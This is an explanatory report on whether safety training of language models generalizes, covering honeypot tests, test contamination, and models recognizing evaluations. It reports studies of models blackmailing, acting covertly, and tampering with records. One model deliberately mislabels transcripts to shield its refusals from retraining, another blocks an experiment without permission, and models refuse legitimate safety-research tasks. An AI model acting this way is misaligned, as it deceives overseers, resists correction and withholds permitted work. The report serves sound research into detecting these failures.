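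The team considers training near the test sensible for narrow problems, such as a specific jailbreak, which is a trick for getting a model to ignore its safety training. If a failure occurs only with one trick, the training can cover nearly every case, so the test score is unlikely to be inflated much. The team saw blackmail as a sign of a much broader failure, and expected direct training "to narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". A developer has to judge how broad a failure is before it has much evidence. Treating a broad failure as narrow is worse than the reverse, because the developer loses the test that would have revealed the mistake.

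### A partial replication at Google DeepMind

Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted Anthropic's method to Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a short list of traits they wanted the model to have, and a larger Gemini model wrote difficult requests for advice and answers that displayed those traits. Each answer was then improved in a separate conversation, as in Anthropic's method. Each training example was one message and one reply.

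The team tested the model in four settings unlike this training:

- The model acts as a therapist while another model plays a client who tries to get it to confirm a delusion.
- The model works as an agent under pressure to meet a target and can do so by breaking a rule.
- The model handles email and faces a threat to its goals or its independence, as in Anthropic's honeypots.
- An auditing model tries for five turns to make it violate one of the listed traits, and changes its tactics along the way.

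Training on advice produced mild to significant improvements in all four settings, and the model's general abilities stayed about the same. This is good evidence that Anthropic's result does not depend on Claude or on Anthropic's own tests. But the team did not train a model on imitation honeypots for comparison, so nobody has yet replicated the finding that such data fail to help elsewhere. The team also used the auditing model to improve its method during development, so that test was not fully held out.

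Even distant data taught the model some unwanted habits. In an early version, the team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification of unclear requests. Each example was reasonable, but there were so many that the model began asking for clarification of questions like "What is 1+1?". In another experiment, the team removed training answers that began by validating the user's emotions. The share of the model's own answers that opened this way fell from 26 to 20 percent, while its score on the delusion test hardly changed. A safety score can therefore stay the same while the model's behavior changes in ways the test doesn't measure.

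### Narrow training against covert actions

The best evidence for generalization from narrow training comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. The study concerned scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Hobbhahn (2025) explains in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the results, that current models don't scheme consistently over long periods. The researchers therefore measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or leaving out important information to deceive someone.

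The training used only one kind of covert action. Each task came with a rule, and the model could complete the task only by secretly breaking the rule. The right response was to decline and explain the conflict. To keep the model from learning to refuse everything, the researchers added nearly identical tasks that it could complete honestly.

They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason from written principles:

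1. The model attempts the tasks with the principles in its prompt, including one against deceiving people and taking covert actions.
2. The researchers keep the attempts in which it acts well and refers to the principles in its reasoning.
3. They fine-tune the model on these attempts after removing the principles from the prompt.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards good actions and ignores the reasoning.

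The researchers then tested the models in 26 other environments, most of them handmade and more realistic than the training tasks, covering sabotage, deliberate underperformance, misrepresentation of facts and other failures. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of runs for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. Hobbhahn says people read the model's reasoning in every flagged case and counted only clear attempts to deceive. A looser definition would roughly double the figures, but the reduction would still be very large.

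The reduction also mostly persisted after further training. The researchers trained one of the models on programming tasks, using more than 100 times the computing power used to train it against covert actions, and its rate of covert actions rose only from 0.3 to 0.8 percent.

Training on a narrow set of tasks greatly improved behavior in many others, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. But the model also learned principles that apply to all 26 environments and practiced reasoning from them. The study did not compare this with training on the same tasks without the principles, so it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that reasons matter more than examples of good behavior, but cannot confirm it.

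A model could also have done well in the new environments by learning to recognize tests of honesty. The researchers counted how often its reasoning clearly stated that its honesty or alignment was being tested. For o3, this rose from about 2 percent of runs to about 5 percent. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in all of those additional runs, they would explain only about a quarter of the 12.6-percentage-point drop in its covert actions. This estimate doesn't account for awareness that the model didn't put into words.

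To see whether remarks about being tested affected behavior, the researchers deleted them from the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Covert actions rose from 13 to 24 percent. When they inserted similar remarks into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24 to 18 percent. The model behaved better when it thought it was being tested, but it still often acted covertly.

Ordinary training can increase evaluation awareness even more. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI reported that one stage of o3's original training had raised it from 2 to 20.6 percent on safety tests, although that stage contained no safety tasks. The model may have learned that thinking about how its work will be graded helps it get a high score. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on the release of Opus 4.5, notes that the model mentions being tested about as often as Sonnet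 4.5 does, although only Sonnet 4.5 had trained on prompts resembling honeypots. Keeping test-like scenarios out of training may therefore do little to prevent evaluation awareness.

It is also hard to tell whether later training removes this kind of thinking or just hides it. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model must record readings that exceed a limit while under pressure to falsify them. Between the end of that training stage and the release of o3, misbehavior fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. OpenAI does not know whether the model now acts honestly for good reasons or has stopped writing such thoughts down. On an impossible programming task, this kind of reasoning fell only slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent.

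### Teaching the reasons before the examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried to teach a model the reasons for good behavior before showing it any examples. They had the model read invented documents about its spec (a text like OpenAI's Model Spec) between its general training and its fine-tuning.

The researchers first showed this with preferences about cheese, using two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One copy read documents that attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other read documents that attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the AI preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and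 culture. The cheese conversations had covered none of these subjects, so the documents had influenced what each model learned from them.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to dilemmas like Anthropic's. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user, while in the tests an agent read its email, discovered that it might be replaced, and had to decide what to do.

| Model | Misbehavior before | After fine-tuning with reasoning | After spec documents and fine-tuning |
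|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The fine-tuning in the middle column followed the first part of deliberative alignment, using examples that included reasoning about the spec. On Qwen3-32B, it matched the combined method when the researchers used much more data, and both came close to zero misbehavior. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of fine-tuning examples needed, at least for tests this easy.

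The tests differed in form from the fine-tuning data, but the researchers knew what failure they wanted to prevent. They wrote the spec to give guidance on self-preservation and protecting one's own goals, the motives the tests try to provoke. For instance, it explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The result shows that a model can apply an explanation learned from documents and short conversations to long tasks. It provides less evidence about failures the researchers did not have in mind.

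Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third added many detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misbehavior. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to justify harmful actions. On Qwen2.5-32B, explaining the values reduced this reasoning from 20 percent to 2 percent, and adding subrules reduced it to 12 percent.

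OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a negative result for a related method. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories, articles and other documents about AIs that behave well. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third copy on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, without any safety training.

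On multiple-choice questions that had been used to write some of the training documents, the three models ranked as expected, with the one trained on examples of good behavior scoring highest. On most tests using realistic conversations, however, whether the documents had shown good or bad behavior made little difference. On agent tasks, the average scores of all three models were statistically indistinguishable. A developer who looked only at the multiple-choice results would have overestimated the method's usefulness.

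The two studies don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's documents described AIs in fictional scenarios, while Li and colleagues' documents explained the model's own spec. OpenAI also didn't fine-tune on good behavior, and Li and colleagues found that the documents and fine-tuning worked much better together than either did alone. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. That benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning included tasks aimed at harmless behavior.

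When the Google DeepMind team used the same approach, the documents improved scores on most but not all of its safety tests, and only after weeks in which the method mainly damaged the model's abilities. The team's early models could recall the traits described in the documents but did not reliably display them in conversation, so testing whether a model can recall its principles is a poor substitute for testing how it behaves.

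### From chat to agents and from one task to another

Safety training can also fail to carry over from conversations to agent tasks. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made such a model behave well in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved on agent tasks.

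Kutasov and colleagues found a similar gap in Anthropic's earlier safety training. When the company trained Claude 4, nearly all of its tasks for teaching harmless behavior were conversations without tools. This had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents. Adding tool descriptions to some of these tasks and using more varied system prompts made honeypot test scores improve somewhat faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

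The UK AI Security Institute had only partial success reproducing the first part of the cheating result on open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on programming tasks that allowed cheating. Many learned to cheat, but how much they then misbehaved varied greatly between tests. One small model framed a colleague in 65 percent of runs but gave misaligned answers to only 5.5 percent of questions about its goals and values. A developer could easily make the same model look safe or dangerous by choosing a different test.

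A recent experiment with a small model gives a more encouraging result. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on tasks in which an agent could get more work done by using more of a shared resource than its instructions allowed. One version was rewarded only for the work. The other also lost a point if it broke a rule at any time. Shen then tested both on release tasks, which neither had trained on. In these, the agent had to publish a piece of work with valid evidence and approval, but the requirements changed while it was working.

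Both versions did all the required work, but the version trained only for results did so without breaking a rule in 53.1 percent of these tasks, compared with 89.1 percent for the version trained with the penalty. The difference shrank to 10.9 percentage points when Shen combined the changing requirements with limits on an outside service. In a separate experiment that trained models on software repair and tested them on sharing out resources, the penalty reduced profitable rule-breaking from 45.2 to 27.4 percent.

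Part of these differences may come from harm that the penalty prevented. Training for results alone taught the model to break rules, raising violations on one resource task from 27.1 to 75 percent. Comparing against that version exaggerates how much safer the penalty made the original model. Shen also built the training tasks and these tests with the same method, stated the rules in the instructions, and chose rules that a program could check. Real users often leave such rules unstated, and many violations are harder to detect.

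*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) offers a mathematical reason why transfer might be difficult. The paper studies control problems, in which a program has to keep a system on course. Programs imitated safe and unsafe controllers about equally well on familiar tasks, but imitated the safe ones much less well on new tasks. The paper proves that in one class of these problems, a small change in the task can require a larger change in the best safe controller than in the best unsafe one. A program that has learned safe solutions to a few tasks is therefore more likely to get the next task wrong than one that has learned unsafe solutions. These systems are far simpler than a language model, so the proof suggests a possible cause but doesn't show that it applies to chatbots.

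### New scenarios for newer Claude models

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the improved methods, scored zero on the company's agentic misalignment tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other scenarios in which recent models would still misbehave. They used an automated auditor to run each scenario 20 times per model.

In one scenario, a model works as a research agent and has raised ethical objections to an experiment. Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, although it told the team each time. In another scenario, a company founder asks the model to help hide a suspicious payment from investors. Opus 4.5 tampered with company records in 2 runs, Opus 4.6 in 8 and Opus 4.8 in 1.

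In a third experiment, Claude models labeled transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt said that Anthropic would use transcripts with this label to discourage such refusals. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of 90 attempts. When the prompt instead said that the label "compliant" would have this effect, the rate of wrong labels fell to 16.7 percent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to protect behavior they considered right.

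These failures differ from blackmail for self-preservation, and some involve the kind of ethical reasoning that Anthropic's newer training encourages. That training might have contributed to the failures, but Lynch and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without it. They also caution against reading the failure rates as estimates of how often models misbehave in real use, because they deliberately searched for failures and tailored some scenarios to particular models.

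## Overlap found in public datasets and reported by AI developers

Researchers choose what a model trains on in an experiment, but they have to look for overlap in datasets and models already in use. Anyone can search a public dataset for test prompts. Most AI companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to rely on what those companies report or on clues in the models' behavior.

### Searching safety datasets for test prompts

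Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a large overlap while studying whether the last text a model is trained on before it is taught to follow instructions affects how well it keeps its safety training. They made six copies of a partly trained model with about a billion parameters and trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy was trained on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. All six then went through the same further training, and the researchers measured how often each refused harmful requests from three public tests.

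They also checked how many of the test prompts appeared in the sources of the safety text:

| Test | Prompts in the test | Prompts also in the safety sources | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 1,000 | 196 | 19.6% |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 2 | 0.4% |

Of the 196 BeaverTails prompts, 185 were exact copies, probably because BeaverTails was one of the datasets Lu and colleagues had used to make the safety text.

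The share of copied prompts limits how far they can distort a score. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request it saw in training and 60 percent of the ones it didn't. It would score 67.8 percent with BeaverTails' overlap and 60.2 percent with AdvBench's, which is too close to 60 to matter.

Lu and colleagues dropped the overlapping BeaverTails prompts before reporting their main results. On the remaining prompts, the last stage of training lowered the refusal rate by 27.8 percentage points for the copy of the model previously trained on safety text and by 33.0 points for the copy previously trained on ordinary web text. The first copy's advantage was much larger on XSTest, where the rates fell by 35.7 and 51.9 points respectively. At least 197 of the 200 XSTest prompts were new to the model, so copied prompts cannot explain the benefit of the safety text.

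The audit compared the tests only with the safety text. The instruction data that taught all six copies to refuse harmful requests also contained safety examples. Any overlap there wouldn't favor one copy over another, but it could make all the scores too high.

This was a small research model, and the audit is not evidence that any company has trained on BeaverTails test prompts. But a developer who combines several public safety datasets without checking them could easily make the same mistake on a larger scale and include a fifth of a well-known test.

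In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ways of training models to refuse disguised harmful requests. One of their comparison models was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safe and unsafe answers. They report that this dataset overlaps with their tests "in topic but not in exact prompt".

That result shows that the training and test sets have no identical items but do cover the same category of failure. They may still share paraphrases or templates, which a search for exact matches cannot find.

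Even when the training data contains no copied test prompts, a model's safety can depend heavily on the form of the question. Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests paired with refusals, after checking that none of these requests came from their tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the model's answers fell from 0.655 to 0.037 on one test, but rose from 0.350 to 0.455 on another that disguised its requests differently. A developer could truthfully report finding no contamination, publish only the first result, and give a very misleading picture of the model.

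### Comparing published prompts with new ones

When the training data are secret, researchers can compare a model's behavior on published prompts with its behavior on new ones. Two small studies did this with safety tests and got opposite results.

Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, an unsigned blog post, examines one insider-trading scenario that researchers published in November 2023. In the scenario, a model gets the chance to make an illegal trade and should refuse. Aithos wrote 200 new versions with the same meaning, from much shorter to much longer than the original, and ran the original and each new version 100 times on each of eight models.

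Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade. Qwen 3 made it in about 31 percent of runs with the published wording and at a similar rate in new versions of about the same length, but rarely in the much longer versions and almost never in the much shorter ones. Llama 3.3 made it in more than 85 percent of runs with the published wording and refused reliably only in the much shorter versions.

Aithos suggests that these two newer models had seen the scenario in training and handled it worse as a result. This is surprising, since people usually worry that contamination will make a model look too safe, but a published test can enter the training data in different ways. A safety dataset would pair the prompt with a refusal. The original research describes how GPT-4 often made the trade and then hid its reason, so a model that had read about the experiment would have read about an AI behaving badly.

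Exposure may also have had nothing to do with it. Claude Haiku 3 was worse near the published wording too, although its training data should predate the scenario. Aithos thinks the original's length and structure may be good at provoking the trade. Researchers tend to publish scenarios that produce the behavior they are studying, so most rewordings would be less effective, just as the luckiest of 20 checkpoints tends to do worse on fresh items. The same explanation could apply to Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3.

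The study has about 20,000 runs per model, so the failure rates are precise. But these rates all come from one scenario, and another published scenario might show the reverse. A better experiment would be to develop many scenarios in the same way, publish a random half, and test later models on both halves.

*Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You*, a preprint by Adrian Wedd, reports that models failed far more often on unseen prompts than on published ones. Wedd wrote 60 harmful requests in March 2026 and kept them private. He compared failure rates on these with those on up to 60 prompts from AdvBench, which has been public since 2023.

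| Model | Complied with AdvBench prompts | Complied with new prompts | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 15.3% | 98.3% | 83 |
| Trinity Large Preview | 36.7% | 88.1% | 51 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 43.3% | 76.7% | 33 |

Elsewhere the preprint gives Trinity's rate on the new prompts as 56.7 percent, which would reduce its gap to 20 points.

Wedd accepts that the new prompts are harder to refuse. He attributes all of Nemotron's 33-point gap and 33 points of Qwen's gap to this difficulty, and Qwen's remaining 50 points to AdvBench prompts in its training data. This assumes that Nemotron was not trained on AdvBench and that the difficulty affects both models equally. The preprint gives no direct evidence for either assumption.

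The harm is also less obvious in the new prompts, which put robots in complicated situations, than in AdvBench's plain requests. A model trained to refuse thousands of plain requests, but never trained on prompts about robots, could show the same gap without having seen any AdvBench prompts. Wedd acknowledges this problem and describes how to solve it by comparing AdvBench with new requests that are equally plain.

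The scoring adds more doubt because a program counted every response without a typical refusal phrase as compliance. Its judgments matched a language model's only slightly more often than expected by chance. Wedd argues that the errors cancel out when the same program scores both sets of prompts, but that holds only if it makes the same errors on both. In another model's test, the program counted 13 of 28 responses as compliance, but 11 of those 13 were empty. Counting the empty responses as refusals lowered that model's compliance rate from 46.4 to 7.1 percent.

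Neither study separates the effect of exposure from the effect of choosing different prompts. Their results are a good reason to include unpublished prompts in a safety test, but a developer couldn't use the results to correct an old score, or even to tell whether it was too high or too low.

### Removing test questions from the training data

Anthropic describes how it searched its own training data for test questions when it built Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. The procedure concerns tests of capabilities such as mathematics and programming:

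1. It searches for exact copies of test questions with their answers and removes any document that contains five or more such pairs.
2. For longer test items, it splits every item and training document into overlapping runs of 20 tokens. It removes a document if more than 40 percent of the runs match those of a test.
3. It removes documents that contain a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that the creators of some tests put in their files so that developers can recognize and exclude them.
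4. Staff then search the remaining data for descriptions of the tests and for fragments of questions and answers.

Each rule lets some test material through. A web page that quotes four questions with their answers would pass the first step. The second step can miss a lightly edited problem. A problem of 119 tokens contains 100 overlapping runs of 20 tokens, and replacing one token in the middle breaks 20 of these runs. Three replacements, spaced well apart, break 60 runs and leave exactly 40 percent intact, so a document consisting of the edited problem would stay in the training data. A lower threshold would catch it but also remove more documents that only happen to share standard phrases with a test. Canary strings work only if people copy them along with the questions, and someone who discusses a problem on a forum has no reason to do so.

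The final search found little contamination for many tests. But rephrased questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students, remained in the training data, along with model-written answers and official solutions. Anthropic had noticed that Opus 4.5 sometimes gave the right answer after reasoning that could not have produced it.

One problem asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The contestant has to write this as a fraction in lowest terms and add the numerator and denominator. The model correctly counted 27,904 suitable sets out of 32,768. That fraction reduces to 109/128, so the correct answer is 237. But the model then subtracted one for the empty set, which its count had already excluded. Its new fraction, 27,903/32,768, would give an answer of 60,671, yet the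 model wrote 237, apparently because it remembered the answer.

A wrong calculation is very unlikely to produce 237 by accident, so that answer is a clear sign of memorization. Safety tests rarely provide such clear evidence. A refusal to blackmail someone looks the same whether the model is reproducing an approved response or reasoning through the situation for the first time.

The text search would also miss most of the overlap that matters for safety tests. Two honeypot scenarios from one template can have different companies, employees and emails, so they share very few runs of 20 tokens. Canary strings could protect a published safety test, and Anthropic encourages people to add them to tests and to models' responses. They are less useful when the same team writes the test and the training data, because the overlap then comes from shared ideas instead of copied files.

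Outsiders also depend on the developer to describe its data accurately, and even a careful description may need correcting. For example, Anthropic's statement about its training on the ARC-AGI puzzles needed a correction.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its suspicion of tests

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late 2025, on scenarios resembling its honeypot tests. It then kept such scenarios out of the training of Claude Opus 4.5, which it released two months later. Both models have since been superseded, but the comparison between them is unusually well documented.

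Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, using about 52,000 prompts, half of them with extended reasoning turned on. The model took a deceptive action twice, both times without extended reasoning. If the prompts were independent, this would put the true failure rate below about 1 in 7,000. But they came from a small number of hand-built settings, so the estimate is precise only for similar situations.

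The model was also much more likely than its predecessors to remark that it might be in a test. Anthropic gave early versions to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and to Apollo Research, which both measured how often it did so:

| Tester | Sonnet 4.5 | Earlier Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, in scenarios where the model faces replacement | 16.6% | Sonnet 4: 3.5%; Opus 4.1: 1.6% |
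| Apollo Research, in tests for deception | 58% | Opus 4.1: 22% |

In Anthropic's own automated audits, Sonnet 4.5 objected that a scenario was suspicious, or refused for that reason, in about 13 percent of transcripts. The rate varied greatly between tests. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in response to all 50 sampled research sabotage prompts but only 10 percent of the financial crime prompts.

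When AISI asked the model directly whether a situation was a test or real use, it did about as well as earlier models, so it had not necessarily become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic thinks the model could already recognize many tests near the start of its later training, and that this training made the thought of being tested more prominent.

Apollo observed no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5, while other models deceived in up to 12 percent of cases on some tasks. Apollo could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5 did not deceive partly because it suspected it was being tested. In at least some cases, the model was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed that it had recognized the test.

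Anthropic suspects that the cause was its expanded safety training, which covered behavior broadly similar to what some of the tests measure, but says it does not have a complete explanation. The model remarked on tests more often as training went on, and a review found many of these remarks in training scenarios about high-stakes decisions by agents. In one, the model wrote that it faced a decision "designed to test my alignment". One would expect this if practice on honeypots had taught the model to recognize them, but other parts of the training were changing the model at the same time.

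The company gives two reasons to trust the good results anyway. In many of its less obvious scenarios, the model behaved well without mentioning testing. Early versions also behaved much as expected from the tests when staff and outside partners used them for real work. During internal use, another Claude model checked about 10 percent of Sonnet 4.5's actions in programming tasks and found no more worrying behavior than before.

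The first reason is better. Programming work rarely gives a model a chance to blackmail anyone or delete evidence of its own misconduct, so months of good behavior there would be weak evidence of what it would do if it had the chance.

### Weakening the model's suspicion

Anthropic also tried to find out how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it were less suspicious. A language model represents ideas as patterns of internal activity, and researchers can weaken a pattern while the model is running. The experiment had three steps:

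1. The researchers looked for patterns related to fiction and testing. They found ten with a tool that separates a model's activity into recognizable components, such as one for "fake or suspicious content". They obtained another four by comparing the model's activity on opposing statements, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real scenario.
2. They weakened one pattern at a time and gave the model the honeypot tests again.
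3. As a control, they weakened ten randomly chosen components by the same amount.

Several of the patterns had grown stronger during training when the model read honeypot scenarios. Weakening any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often on the synthetic honeypots, the group that Anthropic describes as very similar to its training scenarios. The effect on misbehavior depended on the pattern and the test:

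| Test | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 with a pattern weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | about 11% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | over 40% | 0% | a few percent at most |

Misbehavior stayed at zero on the financial crimes test. Weakening random components of the model caused no misbehavior on the synthetic honeypots, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase there.

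Weakening the most influential pattern had the largest effect on the test most like the training data, where it undid 8 or 9 points of the 11-point improvement over Sonnet 4. On research sabotage, it undid only a few points of an improvement of more than 40. This fits the idea that familiarity with a kind of scenario inflated the score on it. But 8 or 9 percent is the highest of 14 results, most of which were between 0 and 5 percent, and picking the highest exaggerates the effect. The two tests also differ in ways other than their similarity to the training data.

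An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly and, with some patterns weakened, misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the synthetic honeypots. The final model never misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, even though it mentioned tests more often under normal conditions. Anthropic concludes that later training also improved the model's behavior in ways that do not depend on it suspecting a test, which seems right.

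A model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect its behavior even when its answer doesn't mention it. In one scenario, an AI has been giving a company's private techniques to students and could delete the evidence before an inspection. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete it and said it would be open about what had happened, without mentioning a test. With one of the patterns weakened, it deleted the files. A tester who excluded only transcripts that mention testing would have kept the original answer and counted it as ordinary good behavior.

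The weakened model also stopped reasoning about whether to delete the files, a step it usually took before misbehaving. The change may have impaired its thinking as well as reducing its suspicion, so the increase in misbehavior may not show exactly how an unsuspecting model would act.

In longer simulated conversations, the weakened model mostly misbehaved by going along with harmful instructions. In one, it managed a mine whose waste was poisoning people downstream and kept putting production first. The unchanged model had called the same situation a test and declined to take part. None of these changes made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse overall than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

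Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers. The company thinks recognizing a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Even so, the test score would overstate how well the model behaves when nothing reminds it of them.

### Claude Opus 4.5 without honeypot training

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the kinds of training data it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness, including everything that resembled a honeypot. It added no training to discourage the model from thinking about tests. The remaining safety data included requests for advice from users facing dilemmas, an approach that Kutasov and colleagues later described in more detail.

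Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of this model in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. In their scenarios, the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research, such as work on making AI models less inclined to protect themselves. In some scenarios, the assistant is itself the model being studied. Another language model plays the user and invents the results of the assistant's actions.

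The researchers had a language model search the transcripts for any mention of a possible test, and people checked the passages it flagged. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 percent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. Even a passing remark counted, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real.

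The same model can appear more or less suspicious depending on the test scenarios. AISI had measured a rate of 16.6 percent for an early version of Sonnet 4.5 the year before, using different scenarios.

Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but it was no worse at recognizing them. When Souly and colleagues asked the models directly, Opus 4.5 was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate in some comparisons. Counting spontaneous remarks is therefore a poor way to measure what a model can recognize.

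A model might recognize a test because the simulated environment looks artificial, for instance when a tool returns implausible results, or because the task itself is unusual. Souly and colleagues also checked the environment separately, by repeating ordinary programming tasks from AISI's own use of Claude in their simulation. The models could hardly tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The most accurate model, the early version of Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

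The sabotage scenarios still stood out, and the models often cited their high stakes and sensitive subject matter. Better simulation cannot remove this clue, because the risky situations that testers most want to examine are rare in ordinary work.

None of the models sabotaged the research. An automated grader flagged some possible cases, but the ones that people reviewed were all false alarms. But Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part, especially when the research aimed to reduce a model's independence. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it secretly, so the result is weaker evidence of how the models would act if they agreed to help. AISI staff also met such refusals in their real work. Sonnet 4.5 once declined to help format the descriptions of these scenarios because the research involved deception.

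### Honeypot training as a possible cause

According to Anthropic, the lower rate in the early version of Opus 4.5 rose during training, and by the end the model remarked on tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic thinks the cause may have been training that taught the model to consider why a user might have written a prompt. One possible reason is to test the model, and it may have applied the same reasoning to the safety tests. OpenAI's o3 had also become more aware of tests during a stage of training that included no safety tasks.

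This does not rule out honeypot training as a cause of Sonnet 4.5's suspicion. Different kinds of training could have the same effect, and removing one might have reduced Opus 4.5's suspicion until another raised it again. AISI's low figures seem to support this, but they come from an unfinished version of Opus 4.5. Suspicion grew as both models were trained, so part of the difference from Sonnet 4.5 may reflect how much training each had received.

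Suspicion of being tested also seemed to have less influence on Opus 4.5's behavior. When Anthropic weakened patterns related to testing, the model misbehaved slightly more on the blackmail test and no more on the tests of research sabotage and framing someone. Misbehavior rose modestly in automated audits, but it also rose, by less, when Anthropic weakened random components, so some of the increase probably came from the disturbance itself.

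Weakening several of the patterns worsened the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and of helping a company deceive its customers, while weakening others improved them. The worse answers were fairly mild. For example, the model might fail to tell users that it had instructions to mislead them, but it did not give them harmful advice.

Anthropic judges the effect on behavior to be "noticeably weaker" than in Sonnet 4.5. If so, besides teaching a model to recognize tests, honeypot training may also teach it to behave especially well when it recognizes one, because the training rewards good behavior in such scenarios. Removing the honeypots would then weaken the link between recognizing a test and behaving well, even if the model remained just as suspicious.

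The results fit that explanation but don't confirm it, because Anthropic used different patterns and partly different tests for the two models, and it warns that the results are not directly comparable. The models also differ in much more than honeypot training, so Opus 4.5 could have behaved well when the patterns were suppressed because other parts of its safety training were better. A proper experiment would train two copies of a model that differ only in honeypot training, and suppress the same patterns in both at several points during training.

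Another Anthropic check suggests that Opus 4.5 associated these scenarios with grading even when it didn't say so in its answers. Researchers gave the model transcripts from the honeypot tests and had it write the user's next message instead of its own. Sometimes it wrote, as the user, that this was a test, and in rare cases it wrote instructions for grading the transcript.

Anthropic no longer relies on its tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing as its main evidence about such misbehavior, because they make models so suspicious. Keeping similar scenarios out of Opus 4.5's training had not been enough to restore the tests' value.

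## Who writes and who holds the test questions

Anthropic wrote both its honeypot tests and the training scenarios that resembled them. A developer could instead give the two jobs to different people and control who may see the test questions. Organizations that certify professionals face the same problem when they also offer courses for their own exams, and have detailed rules for it.

### Rules for bodies that both train and examine

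The National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) accredits certification programs in the United States. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies' *Standards for the Accreditation of Certification Programs* (2021) require "appropriate separation" between certification and training. In the last public draft of that edition, the main rules are:

- People with access to exam content should not create, approve or teach review courses for the exam, and the organization should have firewalls between the two activities.
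- The restriction continues for "a reasonable period" after a person's access ends. Its length depends on how much the person saw, how large the item bank is and how often the program updates its items.
- If the organization sells a review course, buying it must be optional and must not give candidates an unfair advantage. The organization may not present the course as the best or only preparation.
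- A certification board must make the essential decisions independently, and at least one voting member must represent the public.

Under these rules, someone who reviewed 20 items from a bank of 5,000 might be allowed to teach almost immediately, while someone who assembled the whole exam might have to wait until the program replaced it. According to the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *NCCA Standards and Revisions*, the 2021 edition of the standards has applied to new applications since January 2023.

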